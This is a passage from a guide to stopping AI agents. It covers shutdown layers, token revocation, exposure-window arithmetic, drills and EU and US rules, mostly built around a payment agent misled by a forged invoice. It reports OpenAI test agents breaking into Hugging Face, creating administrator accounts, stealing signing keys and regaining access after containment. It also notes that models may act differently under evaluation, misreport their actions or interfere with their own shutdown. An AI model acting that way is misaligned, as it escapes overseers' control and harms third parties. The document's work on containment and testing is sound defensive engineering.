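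Ending the process shuts down the agent's program, but a scheduler may start it again a minute later with the same keys. Withdrawing the model from service cuts every agent off from that model's output, but scripts an agent has already written can keep running without it, and some harnesses switch to another model when their usual one doesn't respond. Reversing the effects, for instance by restoring the old account numbers, repairs damage but doesn't prevent more. Even if the company recovered the whole €48,000, the agent could still pay another criminal. Shutting down every machine wouldn't by itself recover the money.

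### Layer by layer

A company that wants a complete stop has to work through every layer between the agent and the bank, because different people control them.

| Layer | What stops | What can continue | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | New tool calls | Calls already sent; anything that bypasses the gateway | The team that runs the agents |
| Tokens and keys | New tokens, and old ones where the receiving system checks them | Unexpired tokens elsewhere; keys the agent has copied | The company's login administrators; the bank, for keys it issued |
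| Open sessions | Connections that the agent logged in to earlier | New logins, if the keys still work | Each system that holds a session |
| Network | Traffic to and from the agent's machine | Work on the machine itself; orders the bank already has | The network team or cloud provider |
| Access to the model | New decisions by the agent | Scripts already running | The model's provider, or the company if it runs the model |
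| Running machines | The harness and its scripts | Jobs on other machines; automatic restarts | The infrastructure team or cloud provider |
| Queued jobs and sub-agents | Payments not yet sent; helpers the agent started | Orders the bank has accepted | Whoever runs each queue or helper |

The gateway is the best place to start, because one setting blocks every new tool call and the company loses little if the alarm is false. The payment queue should come next, even though the table lists it later, because queued payments will go out without any further action by the agent.

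Revoking an agent's password may not end its open sessions, because many databases check a password only when a program connects. If the agent connected at nine and an administrator revokes its password at ten, the connection may still accept changes to the supplier file at noon. The administrator also has to close the connection in the database.

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. If the paying agent has started a sub-agent to chase missing invoices, and the sub-agent has its own token, stopping the paying agent doesn't stop the sub-agent. The gateway should therefore record which agent started which, so that one command can stop them all. No sub-agent's token should outlast the token of the agent that started it. The company also has to disable the schedule that launches a new paying agent every morning.

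### Why a revoked token can keep working

Some tokens are random strings that carry no information, so a payment system that receives one has to check its validity with the authorization server that issued it. If an administrator revokes the token, these checks fail immediately.

Many systems use self-contained tokens instead. Each token contains its holder's identity, its permissions, its expiry time and the authorization server's digital signature. The payment system can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so the check is fast and works even when that server is down. But revoking a token changes only the authorization server's records, so a payment system that never consults the server will accept the token until it expires.

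OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to other systems, has extensions for revoking tokens and for checking their status. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) is a standard for telling other systems that access has changed. A company can also issue tokens that expire quickly.

| Method | How access ends | Delay after the decision | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
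| Short lifetimes | The server refuses to renew the token, which then expires | Up to one full lifetime | Frequent renewals |
| OAuth revocation | The server marks the token as cancelled | None at the server; until expiry at systems that don't ask it | No effect on local checks of self-contained tokens |
| OAuth introspection | The payment system asks the server about the token before each call | Seconds, plus the age of any stored answer | One more request per call; depends on the server being up |
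| CAEP signals | The server notifies subscribed systems that a session has ended | Usually seconds | Each system has to subscribe, receive the notice and act on it |

Stored answers can undo much of the benefit of introspection. If the payment system reuses each answer for five minutes to save time, a token can keep working for up to five minutes after it is revoked. If the authorization server doesn't respond, the payment system should refuse the payment (fail closed), although an outage will then stop the agent's legitimate payments too.

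An agent that uses OAuth often holds two tokens, a short-lived access token for making requests and a longer-lived refresh token for obtaining new access tokens. The standard lets a server cancel an access token but leave the refresh token valid, which the agent can then use to get another access token. The company should revoke the refresh token, which should also cancel the access tokens that came from it if the server supports this.

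These methods work best in combination. The paying agent could read invoices with self-contained tokens that last five minutes, while the payment system and the supplier file check the token's status before every change. If the agent makes two changes a minute, these checks add hardly any load.

### Okta's kill switch

Okta, which sells login and identity software, documents a "kill switch" for AI agents that requires an administrator to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them.

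The switch is manual. Policy violations and odd behaviour don't trigger it, though Okta lists automatic triggers as a future plan. For now, Okta tells customers who need a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the person on duty.

The third step, disabling the authorization server, also cuts off any other agents that get their tokens from it, and an administrator who knows this may hesitate. A company can avoid the problem by giving the paying agent its own authorization server. It should also add revoking existing tokens to the written instructions, because someone following only the three steps could reasonably think the agent had lost its access.

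### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from an agent's first harmful action until it can take no more. For an agent with a token it is approximately

detection time + decision time + the longer of propagation time and remaining token life.

Propagation time is how long the stop order takes to reach every system that must enforce it. The formula uses the longer of the last two terms because the order spreads while the token is expiring. If the agent renews its token before the order reaches the authorization server, the new token's lifetime starts at the renewal.

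Suppose monitoring takes five minutes to detect that the paying agent is changing account numbers, and the person on duty takes three minutes to decide to revoke its access. The order reaches the authorization server within a minute, but the agent has just received a self-contained token that lasts an hour. The agent can therefore keep acting for 5 + 3 + 60 = 68 minutes and, at two changes a minute, make 136 changes. If every system checks the token's status on each call and the revocation takes effect within one minute, the token's remaining life no longer matters, and the agent has nine minutes to make 18 changes.

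Those 68 minutes are the worst case for a one-hour token. If the decision comes at a random point in the token's life, half an hour remains on average, so the averages are 38 minutes and 76 changes.

By the same formula, cutting detection time from five minutes to one prevents eight changes in either case. With the hour-long token, the total falls only from 136 to 128, but with the per-call check it falls from 18 to 10. Once revocation is fast, the company should therefore spend its money on better detection.

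Spending limits reduce the loss without shortening the window. If the 136 actions were payments of €600, they would total €81,600. The daily limit in the earlier policy would stop them at less than half that, as long as the agent can't bypass the gateway.

A company will usually guess its propagation time wrongly until it has rehearsed a stop and measured it.

### Cutting off the network and the model

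The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that build or run agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC wants them to be able to halt an agent's autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* quotes the phrase "pull the plug". Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

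Cutting both the network and model connections makes sense because neither cut is enough alone. Without the network, the paying agent can't reach the bank, but it can still plan and alter local files if the model runs on the same machine. A script with a valid token can keep sending payments after the model is cut off, even though the agent can no longer make new decisions. The NCSC also advises separating the agent's machine from the services that run the model where possible, which makes it easier to cut one connection at a time.

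DIGIT reports that the advice includes a four-level scale for network restrictions. At the lowest level, the agent has unrestricted network access. At the highest, it has no outside connection and uses a model that the organisation hosts itself. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware. The higher levels also make an agent easier to stop. A company that hosts its own model can switch it off without a provider's help, and one that uses dedicated hardware can turn off the machine without stopping anything else. However, the paying agent can't operate at the highest network level because it has to communicate with the bank.

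NVIDIA has moved this kind of cut-off into hardware. Its security software, Sentry, runs on the BlueField-4, a chip that handles network traffic separately from the processor that runs the agent. In the design NVIDIA (2026) describes, this chip sits on the machine's only path to the model. Sentry decrypts the agent's traffic, checks its requests against written rules, and examines the memory of the agent's environment. Specialised AI models can also look for changes in the agent's behaviour. Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026).

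An agent that takes over its own machine still doesn't control the chip. NVIDIA claims that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds, but that figure covers only enforcement, the last part of the exposure window. If a person still needs eight minutes to notice and decide, the agent in the earlier example makes about 16 changes before Sentry cuts it off, compared with 18 under the per-call check. Sentry would save much more time where its own rules detect the violation. But a payment to a criminal's account looks like any other payment, and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, a German report on the product, describes it as an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect every kind of misbehaviour. Sentry also needs supported hardware, so many companies would have to use a firewall and revoke the agent's key to the model to get the same effect.

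### How OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives unusually precise times for the steps it took to stop them. All times below are UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert points to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that stopping it isn't required |
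| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal server offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the active test runs |
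| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, blocks new runs of the test and cuts network access |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using this family of models has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another saved version from the same family and shuts it down |

OpenAI's summary dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but according to its list of events, staff had begun stopping runs the previous evening.

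In this sequence, stopping one kind of activity did little to stop the others. Ending the active runs didn't prevent new ones from starting, so OpenAI had to block new runs separately the next day. A saved version of the model was still in use six days after staff had reported that the whole model family was shut down. The agents had also created 22 administrator accounts, which would have kept working if OpenAI had suspended only the agents' original identities. OpenAI removed those accounts in the first hours of 20 July.

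The agents would have kept some of their access after any ordinary revocation. On 9 July they had obtained internal server tokens that were valid for a year. They had also stolen the key that the server used to sign its tokens. Anyone with the signing key can make new tokens, so revoking them one by one is pointless. The operator has to replace the key and make every system reject the old one, which also invalidates legitimate users' tokens.

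OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to revoke some stolen Hugging Face credentials. When it asked for that help on 20 July, it learned that the credentials no longer worked. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had already ended the attack without OpenAI's help, two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

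The NCSC's August advice asks organisations to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to identify. That might have shortened the attack, since Hugging Face could have phoned OpenAI while the attack was under way. But if an agent reaches the internet by an unplanned route, its traffic may not carry the identifying label.

### Would faster revocation have helped?

Stopping the agents' runs immediately after the alert of 19 July would not have helped Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion days before. The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July. The alert came a little over 199 hours later, and staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours after that. An instant stop at the alert would have shortened the time from the first extraction to the start of the shutdown by less than 3%.

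On OpenAI's own systems, however, the agents did a lot during those five and a half hours. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from an OpenAI store of passwords and keys. At 16:48 one of them created an administrator account, which staff deleted about eight hours later.

OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff would have had to pause the activity by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But they might not have known what to stop, because the alert concerned unusual requests involving login permissions, and OpenAI only later traced it to the test. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company by type, which should help.

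The best chances to protect Hugging Face came earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have, and on 27 June the on-call staff decided against stopping the test. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Detection and decision took up weeks of the exposure window, while carrying out the stop took a few hours.

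OpenAI also believes that its current monitors, AI models that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident to recognise this kind of behaviour. The claim also doesn't cover whether staff would have acted on the alert. On 27 June there was an alert, and nobody stopped the test.

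### Payments caught halfway

An emergency stop can interrupt a payment agent between any two steps. If the stop comes after the bank has received a payment order but before the agent has recorded it in the ledger, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the next agent or clerk may pay it again.

After a stop, somebody should go through every payment the agent had begun. If the gateway hasn't sent a payment order, the clerk cancels it. If the bank has confirmed the payment, the gateway can complete the ledger entry from the confirmation, without involving the agent. If the outcome is unknown, the payment stays on hold until the bank's records show whether it went through.

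Operators can let an agent that is only making mistakes finish its current invoice before they suspend it, but they should immediately suspend one that may be acting on a criminal's instructions.

Many completed steps can't be undone, but the company can often take a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Suppose the agent changed the supplier's account number, paid €48,000 to the new account, marked the invoice as paid and emailed the supplier to say the money was on its way. The company could compensate by restoring the old number, asking the bank to recall the payment, reopening the invoice and sending a correction.

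After a fraudulent payment, the recall has to come first, because the criminal may empty the account within hours. Restoring the account number comes next, so that no other payment uses the false one, and the email can wait until the afternoon. Software often takes such actions in reverse order, starting with the last step, which would waste time here.

Compensating actions are also high-impact and can go wrong. The bank may refuse the recall because the money has gone. Restoring the whole supplier file from last night's copy would also erase a correct change of address that a colleague made this morning, so the company should restore only the fields that the agent changed. A person, or software with a separate login, should carry out the repairs, because the agent has lost its access and nobody yet knows how much of the information it is using comes from the forged invoice.

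### Keeping the evidence

Ending an agent's process can destroy the best record of what the agent was doing. Its working text, including the forged invoice and any instructions hidden in it, may exist only in the memory of a temporary machine that the cloud provider erases on shutdown. If it is safe to delay the shutdown, the company should cut the machine's network connection, then copy its memory and files before turning it off.

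It should also keep the tool calls with their times, the approvals, the versions of the model and policies in force, and a list of every credential the agent could use. These records show which payments to check and which keys to replace. When OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July, it preserved the server's storage. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account the agents had been using, so they contacted Hugging Face.

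These copies can be dangerous because they may contain working keys. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of a server, and used them to regain administrator access. The company should store evidence where no agent can read it, and replace every key that appears in it. NVIDIA's design keeps tamper-evident records on the separate chip, so an agent that controls its own machine can't rewrite them.

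### Keys that several agents share

If the paying agent shares a payment key with two other agents and the payroll program, revoking the key stops all four. The person on duty may then wait for a manager's permission, perhaps for an hour on payday, and this wait counts as decision time in the exposure window. The bank's records also can't show which of the four made a given payment.

OpenAI designed its test agents to share one credential for an internal server. After the server failed in early July, OpenAI removed that credential from new work. In August, the NCSC advised giving each agent its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, short-lived where possible. It suggests counting API and SSH keys, OAuth access and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning what a failure can damage.

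If a company discovers during an emergency that a key is shared, it must either revoke the key at once or first give the legitimate users new ones. Revoking it at once is usually right if the key could be used to send money to a criminal. The company can still pay salaries by hand that day or a few hours late, but it may never recover a stolen payment.

### Before the agent starts again

OpenAI restored access too soon after its first attempt to contain its agents. On 5 and 6 July, staff revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and blocked the weakness the agents had used. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by another route. The people in charge of the response hadn't known what the agents were trying to do with the weakness, or realised that the agents were exchanging messages and sharing what they found.

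The payment agent should stay off until somebody can explain why it changed the account numbers. If the cause was text planted in an invoice, the company has to find every other invoice with similar text. It also has to reconcile its ledger with the bank's records, or the restarted agent will work from incorrect records.

A paused run's working text still contains the planted instruction, so resuming the run brings back the problem that led to the stop. The company should instead start a new run and issue new keys, since the old ones may have leaked.

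It can then restore the agent's permissions in stages. In the first week, the agent might read invoices and prepare payments for a clerk to send. Next, the agent could regain the right to make small payments to long-standing accounts. The right to edit suppliers' bank details should come back last, if at all.

OpenAI now decides case by case which work may resume, under environment and network restrictions, monitoring and review. It didn't automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity tests. Its revised response plan is meant to settle in advance who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The company whose agent makes payments should also give these two powers to different people. A night clerk should be able to stop the agent on suspicion alone, but restarting it can wait for the finance director's approval.

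OpenAI once paused limited internal access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved. According to Agentpedia (2026), a secondary source, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which its staff had used the model, and added new tests and monitoring of whole runs. The company could similarly give the paying agent the same week's invoices again, including the forged one, with a simulated bank in place of the real one. The new version isn't ready if it pays the €48,000 to the criminal again. Even if it passes, the company still has to try forgeries that the agent hasn't seen, because the fix may work only on the original forgery.

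## Testing checkpoints and emergency stops

The company can test the repaired agent by giving it the same week's invoices again, but it also has to test the checks around the agent and the emergency stop. The policy engine evaluates requests all day, so somebody will probably notice if it breaks. The emergency stop may go unused for a year while people change the systems it depends on, so it could break without anyone noticing.

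Kelly's *AI Agent Kill Switches*, a blog post from a company that sells such controls, gives examples of how an emergency stop can break unnoticed. A software upgrade might change how sub-agents register, so that the stop command no longer finds them. A change to the login system might cause requests to revoke a token to return an error that nobody reads.

Kelly prefers a stop that is exercised during normal operation, such as a heartbeat. The agent must send this signal at regular intervals, or the system shuts it down. If the heartbeat breaks, people notice because a healthy agent stops. But a deceived agent can keep sending the signal while it pays a criminal. For payments, the signal should come from the monitoring system, so that the gateway stops releasing money if monitoring fails to send it.

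### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million when its software traded out of control for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to a stop mechanism that had broken years earlier.

Knight's order router contained an old function that split a customer's order into smaller ones. A counter stopped the function once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether the old function still worked.

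In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. The new code used a setting that had once switched on the old function. As a result, on 1 August the eighth server started running that function without its counter and turned 212 customer orders into four million trades.

A test programme has to answer three separate questions, and Knight had a poor answer to each:

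- Does a check catch the harmful action? Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it.
- Does the stop reach every component? Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved. Staff tried removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old function too.
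- Does the organisation use the stop in time? Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the unwanted positions growing at the opening, but the firm had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

In a review the year before, Knight's staff had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm complied with the rules. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A company testing its agents should start from a list of harmful actions, because checking existing controls won't show which ones are missing.

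### What trading firms in the EU must test

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order.

Each year the firm must assess its systems and controls. Its risk managers write a report, its internal auditors (if it has any) audit the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. The assessment includes stress tests of the trading systems and the kill functionality at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The paying agent's stop should be tested the same way, since a command that freezes 20 queued payments may fail on 400. Knight's monitoring tool lagged and gave inaccurate reports when volumes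 were high.

The regulation also requires alerts to appear within five seconds. Firms must periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, suggests that firms consider retesting after they change the kill switch, replace an outside provider or retrain a model. It warns that many small changes can add up to a large, untested one. Firms should also be able to suspend a provider's algorithm without the provider's consent, and the same right would be a sensible term in a contract for a rented AI agent.

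Testing can be weak even where rules require it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed ten trading firms under the British version of the regulation and found material weaknesses in testing procedures, according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*.

The comparison with trading fails in several ways:

- A runaway trading algorithm produces abnormal volumes, which a numerical limit can catch. One payment to a criminal looks normal.
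- Trading orders have a standard form, and the firm can list those still open. An agent may also act through emails, files and a command line, and no single list shows what remains to be cancelled.
- A trading firm can usually sell what it bought by mistake. Knight's loss was about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, whereas a company may lose all of a stolen payment.
- Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, too many for a person to intervene in each. A clerk who acts within minutes can still prevent most of the damage from an agent that makes two changes a minute.

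Trading rules are therefore a better guide to testing the stop than to testing the verifiers.

### A test programme for the paying agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing the procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. They also suggest chaos testing, which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest responds. The programme below includes both. Its numerical criteria are examples, and a company should set its own based on the losses it can bear.

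| Test | What the company does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests, weekly and after every change | Revokes a test token, closes a test session, freezes a test queue and stops a test sub-agent | Every system refuses the next request within one minute |
| Planted requests | Gives each verifier 60 harmful requests and 60 similar but harmless ones | Policy engine: no errors on the rules it enforces. Clerk and AI verifier: at most six misses and three false blocks each, and no harmful request that both miss |
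| Loss of one verifier | Disconnects the AI verifier, then makes it answer late or unintelligibly | No payment that needs its approval goes out; staff get an alert within five minutes; after recovery, each valid payment goes out once |
| Failure of both verifiers | Disconnects both, then makes both approve a series of forged payments | With both disconnected, nothing goes out. With both wrong, the daily limit still holds and monitoring raises an alert within five minutes |
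| Full drill, twice a year | Stops a running agent that has sub-agents and half-finished payments | The agent can do nothing more nine minutes after its first harmful action; no credential still works; no invoice gets paid twice |

Testers can disconnect both verifiers to check whether the gateway fails closed, meaning that it blocks payments when it can't reach the verifiers. They can also make both verifiers approve a forgery. The gateway then receives two valid approvals and no signal to hold the payment, so this test shows what else protects the company when both verifiers are wrong at once.

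The company must mark planted requests for the gateway so that it never sends the money, but the verifiers mustn't be able to tell which requests are planted. The harmful set should include changed bank details, duplicate invoices, split payments and emails that promise too much. Both verifiers should judge the same requests independently so that the company can count the ones that both miss. If a clerk might phone the supplier, the company should invent a supplier and have a colleague answer the phone.

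Leftover test data can also cause losses. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend exercise, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using it when trading began on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The paying agent's test invoices should carry an expiry date that the gateway enforces.

Testing on a copy of the system is safer, and the EU regulation requires a separate environment for much of the testing of trading algorithms. But a copy may lack a fault that the live system has. A test on Knight's seven correctly updated servers would not have revealed the problem with the eighth. The company can test dangerous actions on a copy, and then test the stop on the live system with an agent that has access only to fictitious suppliers.

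The Five Eyes agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they detect an evaluation, or misreport their actions to avoid being shut down. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so a stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation. The company should vary the timing of its tests and take the results from the logs of the bank, gateway and login system, never from the agent's reports.

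### What to measure

A result such as "the stop worked" hides too much. Besides each verifier's miss and false-block rates and the pair's joint miss rate, the company should record these measures separately:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harmful action until an alert reaches someone who can respond |
| Time to decide | From the alert until someone orders the stop |
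| Time to cut off | From the order until no part of the agent can act |
| Actions after the order | Tool calls that still take effect, including those already on their way |
| Surviving credentials | Keys, tokens and sessions that still work after the stop command reports success |
| Time to safe restoration | From the order until the agent resumes useful work, with the cause explained and the records corrected |

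The exposure window is the sum of the three intervals from detection to cut-off. The company should report the worst result as well as the average, because a stop that usually takes one minute but once took an hour isn't reliable.

Credentials that still work after revocation are the hardest to count. Staff can try every key on their list, but there may be others they don't know about, such as the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created. The drill's organiser can create an unlisted key beforehand and see whether staff find it.

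### How many trials are enough

Suppose the AI verifier stops all 60 planted requests. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a verifier misses nothing in 60 trials, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss, or about 470 in total if the verifier misses one. The programme allows the clerk and the AI verifier up to six misses each in 60 trials. That is the most a verifier can miss and still show, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 80% of harmful requests, the rate assumed in the earlier cost calculations.

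The same arithmetic applies to the pair. No joint misses in 60 requests supports a joint miss rate below about 5%.

The formula assumes that each trial provides new evidence. If the company sends one forged invoice to the verifier 60 times, it learns how consistently the verifier treats that invoice, but very little about other forgeries. A policy engine returns the same verdict every time it gets the same invoice, so 60 runs on that invoice count as one trial.

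An AI verifier's verdicts vary somewhat, so repeats add a little information. Suppose the company runs ten invoices six times each, and verdicts on the same invoice have a correlation of 0.8. The 60 runs are then worth roughly

60 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 12

independent trials, and the upper bound with no misses is about 22% instead of 5%. Changing only the amount on each copy hardly helps if every copy has the same forged letterhead. The trials also have to be representative, since 300 crude forgeries reveal little about a careful criminal.

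Collecting a large sample of a human approver's decisions takes a long time. If a clerk reviews 20 requests a day and one in 50 is planted, 60 planted requests take 30 working weeks and 300 take about three years. If one in 20 is planted, they take 12 and 60 weeks. But the higher rate will probably keep the clerk more alert, so the results apply to normal work only if the company keeps planting requests at that rate.

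### A drill, minute by minute

The company tells its staff that a drill will happen this month, but not exactly when. The drill uses the real gateway, login system and duty rota, with a simulated bank and invented suppliers. A simple script stands in for the deceived agent, so the drill doesn't depend on whether the model acts on a forgery that day.

When the drill begins, two sub-agents are running and three payments are unfinished. One is in the queue. The bank has confirmed another, but the ledger doesn't show it yet. The bank's reply about the third, for €2,400, was lost. The targets are five minutes to detect the problem, three to decide what to do and one to cut off the agent. All the results are invented.

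| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The script starts changing suppliers' account numbers, two a minute |
| 10:04 | Monitoring alerts the clerk on duty |
| 10:05 | The clerk sees the changes and phones the finance manager for permission to stop the agent, but gets no answer |
| 10:13 | A deputy agrees, and the clerk orders the stop; the script has made 26 changes |
| 10:14 | After one more change, the gateway blocks the script and the queue freezes; the login system revokes the tokens of the main agent and one sub-agent, and the stop command reports success |
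| 10:14–10:20 | The other sub-agent sends four emails to suppliers |
| 10:22 | The clerk finds the emails in a log, and an administrator revokes that sub-agent's token |
| 10:30 | An observer finds that a database session opened at 9:55 still accepts changes |
| 10:34 | An administrator closes the session |
| 10:45 | The clerk cancels the queued payment, records the confirmed one, and marks the €2,400 payment as unpaid, although the simulated bank has paid it |
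| 11:40 | Staff restore the 27 account numbers from the change log; comparing the ledger with the bank's records reveals the mistake over the €2,400 |
| 12:10 | The finance director allows a new run, with new keys and permission only to read invoices and prepare payments |

Detection took four minutes and met its target. The decision took nine minutes and the cut-off took 21, so the exposure window was 34 minutes instead of nine. Five actions took effect after the order, and two credentials remained valid after the stop. Safe restoration took just under two hours.

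The slow decision did more damage than the slow cut-off, because the script made 18 changes while the clerk waited for permission. The company should let the clerk on duty stop the agent without asking permission. If that had cut the decision to three minutes, it would have prevented 12 changes. The open database session did no harm in the drill, but an attacker could have used it for 21 minutes, so the stop command should also close sessions.

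The second sub-agent kept running because it had never registered with the gateway, so the login system should refuse tokens to unregistered sub-agents. The €2,400 mistake could have led the company to pay an invoice twice. The ledger should prevent clerks from marking a payment as unpaid until the bank's records confirm that it wasn't made. After making these changes, the company should repeat the drill soon rather than in six months.

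A successful repeat would still be only one trial, and even three successful drills in a row would leave the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 63%. Full drills are mainly useful for finding faults like the unregistered sub-agent. The weekly component tests can provide enough trials to estimate how often each part fails.

### Published results for AI agents

None of the guidance, product documentation or incident reports discussed here describes a full drill of this kind with measured times. The Five Eyes agencies recommend tests but set no target for how quickly a stop should work.

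OpenAI's timeline of July 2026 is the most detailed record, but it describes a real emergency, and nobody had set targets to judge the response against. By the measures above, the clearest failure in the response was the time to cut off, because staff at first overlooked the saved model.

Kelly mentions KillBench, a benchmark that tests whether outsiders can halt a malicious web agent without access to its model or its host computer. A company stopping its own agent faces a different problem, because it controls the keys and the machines. Kelly also cites a 2026 survey of security leaders in which only 5% felt confident that they could contain a compromised agent, and suggests that the others have a stop but have never tested it. That is plausible, but the survey measured confidence, and a company that has never run a drill could overestimate or underestimate its ability to contain an agent.

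## Who must be able to stop an AI system, and who may order it

The drill suggested that the clerk on duty should be able to stop the paying agent without asking permission. It is a separate question whether the law requires a stop, and another whether officials can order a company to use it. A duty to build a stop applies mainly to developers, while a duty to supervise requires the organisation using the system to put a suitable person in charge of it. A public power to order a shutdown lets officials act when a company has not.

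A duty to be able to stop an AI system, the ability to stop it, and the power to order a stop can each exist without the others. The EU's trading regulation requires firms to have a kill function, but a firm can usually decide when to use it. The power to order a shutdown is of little use if the company can't carry it out. In July 2026, OpenAI was still finding saved versions of its models to shut down ten days after staff began stopping the test runs.

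### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes both duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. For the paying agent, a safe state is one in which no payment is half recorded. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

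High-risk systems include those used for listed purposes, such as choosing job applicants or scoring a person's credit, and safety components in regulated products such as lifts. An agent that pays business invoices probably falls into neither group. If the same manufacturer used an agent to reject job applicants, Article 14 would apply.

The duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

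Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so the exception could cover many of the most serious uses. The rule also lets both people rely on the same evidence, so one blurred image could mislead them both.

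An AI verifier can't satisfy Article 14 alone, because the article assigns oversight to "natural persons", meaning human beings. It also can't replace either of the two people who must confirm a biometric match. But Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, so an AI verifier could screen individual actions while a person monitors the system and can interrupt it. This division seems sensible because Anthropic's testers stopped so few dangerous commands, and a person who approves everything without reading it would hardly provide effective oversight.

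Orders from public authorities are based on other parts of the Act. Article 93, for example, lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall its general-purpose model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require AI systems to be built with a way to stop them and would let the government order its use. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would administer both provisions through its cybersecurity agency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026.

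The bill applies to an AI system if its development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. DHS would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

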